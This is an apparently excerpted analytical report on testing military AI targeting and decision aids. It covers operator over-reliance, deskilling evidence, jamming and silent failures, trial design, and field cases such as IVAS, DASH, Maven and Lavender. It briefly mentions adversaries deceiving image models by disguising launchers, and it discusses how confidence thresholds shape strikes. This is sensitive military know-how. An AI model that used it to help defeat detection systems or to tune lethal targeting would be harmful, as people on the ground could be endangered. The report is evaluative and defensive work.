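| Main task after the operator took it back | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help in routine work and hurt after a breakdown. The effect on workload was weak and varied between experiments.

The trade-off seemed sharpest where automation chose the action as well as analysing information. In the six experiments where it did so, the correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The −0.90 figure is less reliable because it appears to rest on only two of the six experiments. If it holds, an aid that recommends which vehicle to strike would leave crews worse prepared for its failure than one that only labels vehicles.

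An earlier experiment on weapon release fits that idea, although it tested working automation. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), the computer either did the whole job or only found and identified the target, leaving the pilot to release the weapon. People responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they kept the release decision.

The meta-analysis also relies on rankings, which don't show how large a loss was, so a delay of two seconds and one of two minutes could count equally. Most participants were students, and none of the experiments had trained them beforehand with automation failures. Results also varied widely between experiments. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports almost no link between the degree of automation and performance after takeover,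 and better awareness with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, doubt that anyone can predict performance in a complex workplace from such experiments. The meta-analysis gives a programme office good reason to test takeover with its own crews, but not a way to estimate the result.

### Airline pilots' skills

In 2016 Haslbeck and Hoermann reported a simulator study in which 126 airline pilots, who had used automation for years, flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience.

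In 2014, Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

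The two results are compatible, because a pilot can fly less precisely than a colleague and still fly acceptably. But they suggest testing different things. A test that only asked drone operators to tell launchers from lorries in clear pictures might miss a decline in their ability to plan a search or notice that a sensor has failed.

Published figures for soldiers are harder to find. The Patriot officers' tracking skills had weakened in 2003, plausibly because they relied on the machine, but the Army instead blamed what they had trained for.

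### Endoscopists before and after AI

AI aids for colonoscopy are a closer parallel to the drone aid. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The aids mark suspicious spots on the live video, much as the drone aid draws boxes around vehicles.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such an aid in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared unaided examinations in the three months before the aid arrived with unaided ones in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre while doctors got used to the aid. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

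Before the aid, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Other changes are harder to exclude. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with the aid, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded. The second group was slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, and had more men, which raises it. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. Rates also fell most at the centres where they started highest, which could partly be a return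 to normal after an unusually good period. There was no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when most of the searching takes place. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

Another reason for caution is that doctors using the aid found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without help before the centres introduced it. Either their skill had fallen so far that the aid could not make up for it, or something else had lowered detection there. The data are not enough to tell which.

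Later studies have not found the same result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 100 or more examinations without an aid, a similar number with one, and another set after it was removed. They counted polyps of at least 5 mm, which doctors can record without waiting for a laboratory.

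| Doctors | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last stages in either group. This is better evidence than the Polish comparison because the researchers planned the removal and followed the same doctors through every stage. But it doesn't rule out a loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last stage. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so improvement with practice could hide some skill loss.

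*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital put aids in half of its examination rooms, and the study analysed 4,712 patients in two matched groups. Detection in the rooms without an aid did not decline. Its doctors may have kept their skill by working regularly in both kinds of room, although the Polish doctors also alternated. On present evidence, a large loss of skill within a few months looks unlikely for experienced people who still practise unaided, but a modest loss remains possible.

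van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, object to calling every such change harmful. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, they argue, people practise that part less and attend to others, which becomes unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or misleading. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Replying to the letters, the Polish team described its own work as generating hypotheses and asked for controlled trials.

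After the aid arrived, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with it and 22.4% without it, so it seemed to add about 3 percentage points. But if the 28.4% they found before it arrived was their normal unaided rate, the aid had added nothing overall. A military trial that switches an aid on and off among crews who have used it for months could exaggerate its value in the same way. Testers therefore need to record the crews' unaided performance before the crews first use the aid.

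### Jamming and lost links

Military equipment loses its support more often than hospital equipment because an enemy tries to cut it off. An enemy can jam a link by transmitting noise or a stronger signal on the same frequency, so that the receiver can't pick out the real message. Terrain, distance and a unit's own decision to stay off the radio can also cut the link. Crews can therefore expect to work without some of their equipment on an ordinary mission, and have to plan for it.

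When a link fails, the operator's loss depends on where the software runs. Suppose a drone sends video to a ground station and a model on a distant server labels it. If the link to the server fails, the labels vanish but the video continues, and the operator can search by eye. If the link from the drone fails, both disappear. If the model runs on the drone, it may keep detecting vehicles after that link fails, but nobody on the ground can see the results. Each case needs a different response, and an operator who sees only a frozen screen may not know which has occurred.

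Partial jamming is a harder case because the video may arrive with missing frames and smeared blocks, and the model will still label it. An operator who sees boxes on the screen could reasonably think the aid is working.

### An aid that stops and an aid that goes wrong

When an aid stops, the operator knows there is a job to take over. In a silent failure, the labels look the same as before, so the operator has to notice the problem before doing anything about it. Onnasch and colleagues analysed obvious breakdowns, in which people had to resume the automated task. They counted failure to spot wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, not as a failure to take over, so the −0.34 in their results does not describe silent errors.

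A silent failure can be much worse than an obvious one. Suppose a launcher appears every three minutes on a busy road. If the aid visibly stops and the crew needs 45 seconds to resume a full search, the crew may miss a launcher in one of every four such failures. If the aid silently stops detecting launchers and the crew takes 12 minutes to notice, about four launchers pass without a label.

Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. A gradual decline in performance is hard for a supervisor to see, though engineers often count it as a strength, and automation can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. Image models tend to decline gradually as light fades or video worsens. One remedy is to make the failure obvious with a separate check on the video, which removes the labels and displays a warning when quality drops below a set level. This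 check can fail too, so testers have to try it with video just above that level as well as far below it.

An enemy may also deliberately cause a silent failure, for example by covering launchers so that the model classifies them as lorries while the video stays clear. A check on picture quality would miss this, and only an operator who still looks at unlabelled vehicles could catch it.

### What the rules say about safer modes

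The Department of Defense's 2024 manual partly covers testing with the aid switched off. It requires testers to help monitor fielded systems, with automatic alerts and a way to disengage a system or "revert to prior versions or safer modes" if it performs badly. The simulations it requires must cover degraded states, and survivability tests must include attempts to deceive the model.

These provisions mostly concern what the equipment can do, but whether a mode is safer also depends on the people working in it. For a labelling aid, the safest setting may be no labels at all, but only if the crew can still search a road unaided. Reverting to an older version of the model might bring back weaknesses that newer operators have never encountered. The manual's item on unexpected behaviour is a sound basis for a takeover test, but it sets no limit on how long users may take to react.

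A programme could therefore show that the off switch works within a second and still know little about the next ten minutes.

### Running a degraded-mode test

Before any crew uses the aid, testers have each crew search several recorded or simulated missions without it, and log the launchers found, the false reports and the time each search took. They then randomly assign some crews to use the aid and the rest to carry on without it. The second group shows how much performance would have changed anyway, through practice, new staff or a change of season. Without that group, testers would have the same trouble interpreting a fall in performance as the Polish researchers had.

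The first group then trains with the aid until fluent and uses it on missions for several weeks, because crews tested on the second day would still be searching by habit. The missions should include the crews' usual competing duties.

Then the testers interfere with the aid, without warning and well into a mission. Some crews lose the labels completely, while others keep receiving labels that are wrong. The most realistic way to produce wrong labels is to run the actual model on video degraded the way jamming would degrade it. The crew should be on a simulator or a range where a bad report can't lead to a real strike.

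Testers record three measurements from the moment of the change:

- Detection time runs until the first sign that the crew has noticed, such as a remark over the headset or a switch to a manual search.
- Takeover time runs from then until the crew is searching the whole area again.
- Errors are the launchers missed and the false reports made until performance returns to the crew's own unaided level.

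Crews that never notice the change have no detection time to average, so they need careful handling in the analysis. Suppose six of ten crews notice wrong labels after an average of two minutes, and the other four never notice during a 20-minute run. Averaging only the six gives two minutes. Counting the other four as 20 minutes each gives 9.2 minutes, which is the lowest the true average could be. Reporting that four crews in ten missed the failure is clearer than either average.

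Testers should not use surprise failures too often. Bainbridge warned against raising the failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because operators will then stop trusting the system. Testers should explain afterwards that they caused the failure, or the crew may return to their unit with an unfairly low opinion of the aid.

The last step is to retest the crews after several months with the aid off, using new missions of the same difficulty because crews may remember where the launchers were in the old recordings. Between the tests, half of the crews with the aid could do one unaided mission a week to test whether the practice that Bainbridge and the letter-writers recommend is enough to keep the skill.

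Testers need about 350 launchers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a moderate loss, such as a fall from 70% to 60% in the share of launchers found. Twelve crews could reach that number by searching for about 30 launchers each, but crews differ in ability, so a real test would need more.

### Weighing the loss against the gain

Suppose the test gives these results for every 100 launchers:

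| Crews | Unaided at the start | Six months later, aid working | Six months later, aid off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the aid | 70 found | 88 found | 58 found |
| Never used it | 70 found | Not applicable | 68 found |

Unaided scores fell by 12 launchers among crews that had used the aid and by 2 among the other crews, so using the aid accounts for about 10 of the 12. The aid's benefit is 20 launchers, the difference between 88 for crews using it and 68 for crews without it. A test that compared only the aid's users with it on and off would put the benefit at 30, because it would include the skill they lost by using the aid.

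The aid is still worth having if it usually works. Crews who rely on it do as well as crews without it if it works on a third of missions, because a third of 88 plus two-thirds of 58 is 68. If it works on nine missions in ten, they find 85 launchers in 100. A force might sensibly accept the loss of skill for that result.

The calculation assumes that failures happen at random, which would be reasonable for a faulty server but not for jamming. An enemy with few jammers is likely to use them when it is moving its launchers, so the missions without labels could be the ones with the most launchers to find. If half of the launchers appear during the one mission in ten when the aid is off, the crews find 73 in 100 instead of 85. Testers can ask intelligence staff when jamming is likely and weight the results accordingly, before the programme decides how much unaided practice to pay for.

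## Field trials, exercises and use in war

In trials with and without a device, soldiers sometimes do better without it. In June 2022 the US Army ran such a trial of the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a goggle that shows maps, a compass, night-vision images and the picture from the soldier's weapon sight in the soldier's view. IVAS does not recommend targets, so its trials are not evidence about over-reliance, but few public reports compare the same unit with its old and new equipment so directly.

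### The Army's IVAS headset

DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, from the annual report of the Pentagon's operational test office, describes a trial at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the IVAS headset and one with its existing equipment. Soldiers also fired on three ranges, alone, in pairs and as squads, using both sets of equipment on every range by day and by night.

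The company was more successful on its missions with its existing equipment than with the IVAS headset. On the range for pairs, soldiers wearing IVAS hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as dizziness, eyestrain or nausea. Soldiers' reasons for disliking the headset included difficulty shooting and an inability to tell friend from foe.

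The range results are stronger evidence than the missions, because there were only three missions and the one with existing equipment may have gone well by chance. DOT&E's annual report gives the direction of each difference but not the size, because the detailed results are in a separate report.

Earlier tests of individual components had gone better. In March 2022, three months before the company did better without the headset, the headset met its requirement for the average time between failures serious enough to stop it working. Developers had also improved the display, although the improvement varied between headsets. But soldiers were no more satisfied with the sensors or with their own ability to detect and recognise the enemy. A programme office that tracked only reliability and display quality would have seen progress.

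DOT&E later said that it could not determine whether the version of IVAS in the June trial was fit for service, because that version was not representative of the one the Army meant to mass-produce. The programme office's 2024 events with the improved version were not meant to take place in realistic conditions. The Army then cancelled the assessment planned for April 2025 and, according to DOT&E, gave up testing, producing or fielding any version of IVAS. The Army therefore never ran the comparison on the version it intended for most soldiers.

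The Army had already bought nearly 10,000 of the earlier IVAS headsets. It will put them into storage, apart from some it may use for testing, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). The report puts the programme's estimated cost at $1.8 billion. Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026) quotes GAO on an Army evaluation in which soldiers found the headsets hard to wear and noted that they "did not perform better than existing equipment".

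### A survey with no pass mark

Two months before the Fort Bragg trial, the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) criticised the IVAS programme for never deciding how much soldier acceptance was enough. Testers had surveyed soldiers after each major test and used the answers to change the design. Programme officials said that soldiers who did not love the headset would not use it. The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on equipment that soldiers might not use or might use in unintended ways.

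The Army objected that this figure was the ceiling of a ten-year contract. It also argued that acceptance is a poor target, because soldiers initially disliked night-vision goggles, machine guns and the vehicles that replaced horses. Fatigue, weather and familiarity with old equipment also affect ratings.

The Army was right that low early ratings are a weak reason to cancel a programme. But officials who set no minimum in advance can treat any result as good enough. They could have set a minimum for performance as well as ratings, such as hitting at least as many targets as with the existing equipment. At Fort Bragg the ratings agreed with pairs' shooting results on the range, so it is hard to blame the ratings on a dislike of anything new. Outsiders cannot check how opinion had developed up to then, because the published audit blacks out the survey results.

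### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Unlike IVAS, the tools in the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) make recommendations to battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. In each two-week event, software developers build tools for one part of the job while battle managers test them and give feedback. American and Canadian operators took part in the first event, in April 2025, according to AFCEA, a defence communications association. The colonel in charge told Breaking Defense that the machines' errors were "on par with human error".

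The second and third events produced the most widely quoted figures. In July, the tools ranked the weapon systems available to attack a target. In September, they drew up courses of action for problems such as an airstrike, a damaged air base or a disabled ship. The figures come from *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* and *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, both by Henley, a public affairs officer for the wing that hosts the experiments. The ten-minute baseline comes from a participant quoted in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, by a DefenseScoop reporter who watched part of the event.

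| | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapon systems to targets | Draw up courses of action |
| Time for people alone | About 10 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time for the software | Less than 10 seconds | Less than 1 minute |
| Number of options | 30 times as many as people alone | More than people alone, no figure |
| Quality | Accuracy "on par" with people | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% valid |

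The times are hard to interpret. Going from ten minutes to ten seconds would be 60 times faster, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster in July. For September he said "up to 90%" faster, which would cut 19 minutes to about two, rather than to less than one. The figures may measure different things. For example, only some may include the time a manager needs to read the result. The Air Force has not explained when the clock started and stopped.

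If people and software are each wrong 20% of the time but the software produces 30 times as many options, it also produces 30 times as many wrong ones. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reading the 300 solutions for one problem at two seconds each would take a manager ten minutes, as long as the whole job took without the software.

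A manager in that position has to rely on the software's ranking and look only at the first few options. The error rate among those few therefore matters much more than the rate among all 300, but the Air Force published only an overall comparison. Ohlund also estimated that one company could have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90% with a single correction to its code, but the managers in July used the uncorrected tool.

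### Why people did so badly in September

Ohlund gave reasons for caution about the September result in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and gave them an hour to solve them. One junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. The participants also worked with unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew. Only 48% of their attempts produced valid plans, which may be a fair result for those conditions but is a poor estimate of what a trained crew would achieve with its own equipment.

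The comparison also sets the best of several tools (97%) against the people as a group (48%). The Air Force did not publish the scores of the other tools or of the best human team. The company with the winning tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and rewritten the text of the briefing material so that its software could use them. The software received the same 20 pages or so as the people, but in wartime nobody may have time to prepare such material so thoroughly.

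Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, but he cautioned that they remain a risk. He also said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational planners. Drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out, so an error in an earlier step could make a valid option useless.

### The missing result for people and tools together

The purpose of DASH is teaming, but the 97% and 48% scores are for software alone and people alone. Managers using the best tool might have exceeded 97% by rejecting its few bad plans, or fallen below it by replacing good plans with their own. Teams in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger than the human. The organisers compared crews with and without the tools at the end of the July event, and researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected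 data on workload and teaming there. Henley's article includes no results from either that separate the crew's contribution from the software's.

She does report that operators' trust rose during the September event. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had been sceptical, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. This is a sensible way to treat a draft plan, and it would count as calibrated reliance if Nguyen and her colleagues found and fixed the faulty 20%. To show that they did, the organisers would have to publish how many faults the operators corrected, how many they missed, and how often they made a correct item wrong.

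Later events have followed the same pattern. In May 2026 the Air Force combined several tools in a larger experiment. Ohlund told DefenseScoop afterward that decisions were significantly faster and that the data analysis was continuing. At the latest DASH event, which the Air Force announced in September 2026, a Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* quotes Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory, who cited workload data to support the view that the two services face similar decision problems. This finding does not show whether the crew caught the software's mistakes.

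### Twenty people and two thousand

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven and combines image recognition with other intelligence to help staff identify targets. Its best-known result comes from exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised targeting with it. About 20 people using Maven are said to have matched the targeting cell of more than 2,000 people used in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American-led war in Iraq that began in 2003. Kahn and colleagues repeat this claim from a 2024 study by Probasco.

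The claim rests on a comparison between a modern exercise and a wartime organisation from about two decades earlier. The published comparison is not with a second group of 20 working through the same targets without Maven. Communications, satellite images and databases all improved over those years, so a modern staff would presumably need fewer than 2,000 people even without Maven. The larger figure also counts support staff, and other people may have done some of the equivalent work before the exercise began. The wartime cell also had to deal with real enemies who were trying to hide.

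Kahn and colleagues also write that Maven cut the time for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. This may be the staffing claim in another form, since going from 2,000 people to 20 is also a factor of 100. If the corps had used a hundredth of the people for a hundredth of the time, each person-hour would have achieved 10,000 times as much, which is hard to reconcile with "comparable" performance.

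A large saving is still plausible. Staff in 2003 may have spent most of their time copying coordinates between systems and telephoning other headquarters, and software can do much of that. But if a target once took 100 hours of combined work and now takes one, some of the 99 saved hours may have been spent checking. The number of people involved doesn't show how much of the saving came from less checking. Testers could have investigated this by planting false targets in the exercise, counting how many the 20 people approved, and comparing the result with that of a second cell running the same scenario by older methods.

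### Maven in the war with Iran

In 2026 US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively in the war against Iran. Kahn and colleagues, relying on press reporting by Manson, write that information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. They consider aids like Maven a key part of how the United States could attack thousands of targets in a short time. The claim about speed comes from journalists and people familiar with the operation, not from a test. It doesn't cover how many recommendations the staff rejected or how many of those they approved were wrong.

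Maven may also have changed since the exercises. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*, it reportedly now includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. If so, staff have to check fluent written answers as well as image labels, which the earlier exercises may not have tested. The Pentagon's 2024 test manual excludes generative AI, so it would not cover Claude. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to decision aids. They think staff have trouble independently verifying the recommendations of these aids under time pressure. This is plausible, but they infer it from how the systems work rather than from measurements in Iran.

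Commanders have also vouched for other tools used in the same war. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports this judgement from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of the Air Force's special operations command. He is well placed to know what his crews value, but estimating how many aircraft the tool saved is harder because it requires knowing what would have happened to the same flights without it.

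### Israel's targeting aids in Gaza

Israeli forces have used two tools, the Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza and to search large databases of suspected combatants. The first press reports about Lavender claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike, which made it the most prominent alleged case of wartime automation bias. The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

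Drawing on later reporting by Dwoskin, Kahn and colleagues also conclude that the first reports that decisions took seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, commanders made the main decision before any operator saw a recommendation.

The drone aid from the first section illustrates the difference. At its normal setting, it labels 110 of 1,000 vehicles as launchers, and 20 of those labels are wrong. Suppose a commander tells the unit to lower the aid's confidence threshold for applying a label. The aid now labels 200 vehicles, finding 98 of the 100 launchers instead of 90, but 102 of the labels are wrong. An operator who accepts every label would report about five times as many ordinary vehicles as before, without having become any less careful. Training that operator about automation bias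 would not change the commander's setting.

Even if this explanation is correct, operators may still have accepted recommendations they should have questioned. It also would not make the resulting strikes lawful or wise, since commanders are responsible for the threshold they set. Press interviews, the military's statements and the researchers' reading of later reports are indirect evidence about what operators did. In the experiment with a replica of an Israeli aid, personnel preferred recommendations from human officers, but they were not working under the orders or at the pace of the war.

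Investigators could not judge a check by its length alone, even with an accurate figure. A few seconds may be enough for an officer confirming a target that others have studied for days, but far too little for the only person who looks at it. Investigators would also need to know who had examined the target beforehand, what they had seen, and whether anyone could stop the process.

### Speed, volume and reliance

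An operator who accepts every recommendation without reading it will always be the fastest. Suppose a tool takes one minute to produce a plan that a battle manager would need 19 minutes to write. A manager who spends ten minutes checking the plan finishes in 11 minutes, while one who approves it immediately finishes in one. A test scored on time would rank the second manager higher, even if the plan would have sent a tanker aircraft within range of enemy missiles.

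A high volume of approvals is equally ambiguous. A headquarters that approves 1,000 recommendations a week may have an excellent aid and careful staff, or staff who have stopped checking the recommendations. Shereshevsky also raises the possibility that a state fighting an enemy it deeply hates would attack as many targets as its staff could handle even without such aids. A large number of strikes may therefore reflect what commanders wanted. He thinks only further empirical research can determine how much the aids add.

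A low rate of human intervention does not prove over-reliance either. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy instructs to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the take-off angle, and a pilot who corrects it makes a crash more likely. The right rate of intervention here is close to zero because long experience has shown that the computer does this task better. Nobody has published comparable evidence for Maven or Lavender.

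### What logs of accepted and rejected advice could show

Software that presents recommendations can record what each operator did with them. A useful entry would include the recommendation, its stated confidence, the model version, whether the operator accepted the recommendation, how long they took and whether they opened the underlying images. Over several months, a unit could see whether operators accept fewer recommendations at dusk, when the aid performs worse, and whether they check more briefly as they get used to it.

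Acceptance counts can mislead in service just as they do in tests. Suppose two units use the same aid, and each receives 1,000 recommendations, 825 of them right. Both units accept 900 and reject 100.

| | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 765 | 135 | 60 | 40 |
| Unit B | 820 | 80 | 5 | 95 |

The logs show that units A and B each accepted 90% of the system's recommendations. But unit A accepted 77% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 46% for unit B, and rejected 12 times as many right ones. These differences can be found only if someone establishes afterwards which recommendations were right.

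Establishing whether a recommendation was correct is difficult in war, because a strike may destroy the evidence and the enemy may hold the ground. Analysts could review a random sample of recommendations using information that arrived later. They should not know what the operator decided, and they need sources that the aid did not use, because otherwise they may repeat its mistakes. The sample also has to include rejected recommendations, which units have little reason to investigate. If analysts reviewed only accepted recommendations and found 15% wrong in unit A and 9% wrong in unit B, they could not tell whether unit B had better operators or had received better recommendations. Even telling those two rates apart reliably would require reviewing about 460 accepted recommendations from each unit.

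The log can also change what operators do. If the software requires a written reason for each rejection but not for an acceptance, a busy operator will find it easier to accept. Asking for reasons in a small random sample of both acceptances and rejections would remove that pressure. Operators who expect investigators to use the log against them may also open every image briefly without studying it, and the record of opened images would then be weak evidence of what they had examined.

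It is not clear from public sources whether any force keeps logs like these. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon preserve records of these systems' outputs for auditors, and that operators carefully review each AI-generated target. The recommendation implies that they consider present requirements inadequate, but some units may already keep such records. Military software often logs its users' actions for technical reasons, and a force would have good grounds for keeping the results secret. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to save a readable account of their reasoning. That would help engineers investigate a bad recommendation, but that account alone would not show whether anyone had read it.

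Programmes could monitor operators as well as the fielded AI that the Pentagon's 2024 manual covers. They could set an alert for when operators keep accepting the aid's output at the same rate while its accuracy falls, or when one shift's checks become much shorter than another's. An alert would only be a reason to look more closely, since shorter checks may just mean an easier week.

A unit could then test the explanation without planting false targets in a live operation. It could take old recommendations whose outcomes analysts have since established, hide those outcomes, and have operators from another unit judge the recommendations on the same software at the usual pace. If these operators accept the same wrong recommendations as the first unit did, the fault probably lies in the display, the time allowed or the evidence itself. If they reject them, the first unit's habits or orders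 need attention.

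## Who serves as the test operator

Comparing operators from two units is fair only if the operators are alike, and the results of a programme's test depend just as much on who the operators are. A golden crew is a hand-picked or unusually expert crew used in a test instead of typical operators. Its results show how some of the best people in the force perform with the aid, but operators of all skill levels will use it.

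### How golden crews come about

Test operators can differ from ordinary soldiers even when nobody intends to skew the test, because ordinary units are often deployed or short of staff and testers need people who can stay for weeks. The U.S. Army partly solves this staffing problem with dedicated test units. When it tested a Patriot upgrade in June 2022, it used soldiers from an air-defence test detachment, according to its article *Air Defenders test newest Patriot Missile upgrades*. One of the detachment's sergeants said that incoming soldiers would find the new interface easier to learn. He may well be right, but a trial with new soldiers would be more direct evidence than the opinion of someone whose job is testing Patriot.

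Experienced crews also save money and time. They need less instruction and waste fewer days on the range, and a programme that fails a test because of an operator's mistake may have to pay for a retest.

Programme staff usually want the system to pass, too. Hawley's team evaluated human performance in the operational test of PDB-6, software meant to fix the Patriot problems exposed in 2003. He writes that the team came under "enormous pressure" to support the software's release on the promise of later fixes. The release request mostly left out the crews' difficulties, even though mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still far too common during the test. Officials who want a system to pass have a reason to ask for the best crew in the battalion next time.

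In early developmental tests, engineers or contractors often operate the system because the software changes too quickly to train troops on it. This works well for finding software faults but poorly for finding ways troops might misunderstand the system. The developers of the mine map described earlier, for example, would never have read a green road as clear.

Under American law, employees who worked on a system may not run its operational tests, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Title 10, §4171*. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* also generally bars contractors who took part in developing or producing a system from helping to set the criteria for collecting data or assessing performance. But the service still chooses the soldiers for the test, and the developer may train them.

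### What a golden crew hides

Suppose testers measure how many of 100 launchers two groups of crews find, with and without the drone aid:

| Crews | Without the aid | With the aid | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | 85 | 90 | 5 |
| Typical | 60 | 80 | 20 |

A programme that tested only golden crews would expect units to find 90 launchers when they will find 80. It would also estimate the aid's benefit at 5 launchers instead of 20, and might therefore cancel a useful aid. Staff who pick the best crew to help their system pass can make it look less useful than it is.

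If the aid alone finds 82, the golden crews do better than the machine and the typical crews do worse. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled show the same pattern. A golden crew can make a team look successful for a reason that won't apply in most units.

*Proposed Standard* (2025), from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body, announces work on a standard for testing people and AI together. The society considers it critical that AI works "in realistic conditions with actual users". A golden crew, made up of the force's best operators, would still fit that wording because its members are actual users too.

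### Novices and experts with the same aid

The closest comparison in the evidence is the small Norwegian colonoscopy study, in which the same aid raised detection among less experienced doctors but not experienced ones. This fits the table above.

In the aircraft-recognition experiment, participants who had done well in practice changed their answers less often after AI advice. Expertise seems to protect less against complacency, which Parasuraman and Manzey found in both experts and beginners. A golden crew's success in rejecting visibly wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to how typical crews will perform, though its lapses in monitoring are probably a better guide to theirs. This is an inference from other fields, because published comparisons of novice and expert soldiers using the same targeting aid are hard to find.

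### Which findings carry over

The evidence on reliance comes from very different groups of people.

| Participants | Likely to hold for a typical operator | Unlikely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | Feedback on an aid's answers helps people predict its mistakes | How often they accept wrong advice, since they have little skill and little to lose |
| Students and local volunteers | Busy people monitor less well, and more vehicles reduce awareness | Error rates, and the number of vehicles one person can supervise |
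| Cadets and trainee officers | Being able to check a target by eye reduces dependence on advice | Behaviour after months with one aid |
| Aviators | Stated trust is an unreliable substitute for a record of use | How well they divide work between themselves and automation |
| Conscripts and reservists | Who makes a recommendation affects whether people approve it | Skill levels, which depend on how recently a person served |
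| Experienced crews | Mistakes that survive long practice | Overall scores |

The entry for aviators is tentative because it relies heavily on one study of 17 experienced Army aviators. A soldier with two weeks on a console has much less basis than they do for deciding which tasks to hand over.

Kahn and colleagues chose their stand-ins, the cadets, more deliberately, because cadets receive military training, learn about AI and will become Army officers. That supports using them to study future officers, but enlisted soldiers also operate military aids, and most of them have not spent years at a selective academy.

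The evidence on conscripts and reservists is indirect. It comes from the Israeli targeting experiment, which is relevant because Israel's forces depend heavily on both. Controversy in Israel over AI targeting aids may have made the participants' preference for human sources stronger than it would be elsewhere. A reservist who last used the software a year ago may also have forgotten the conditions under which it fails, and an experiment with no learning period cannot measure this.

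Testers usually learn more from experts' mistakes than from their successes. Less experienced officers are probably also prone to the errors that experienced officers made in the Navy's TADMUS research. If the experts had avoided those errors, testers could not have assumed that a new crew would avoid them too.

### Eight operators

Even without a golden crew, a small test can miss an important kind of operator. In the threat-detector experiment described earlier, about one person in five was a "disbeliever", who hardly trusted the machine. A test with eight randomly chosen operators would therefore have about a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of including no disbelievers.

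| Share of operators with the trait | Chance that eight include none | Operators needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 17% | 14 |
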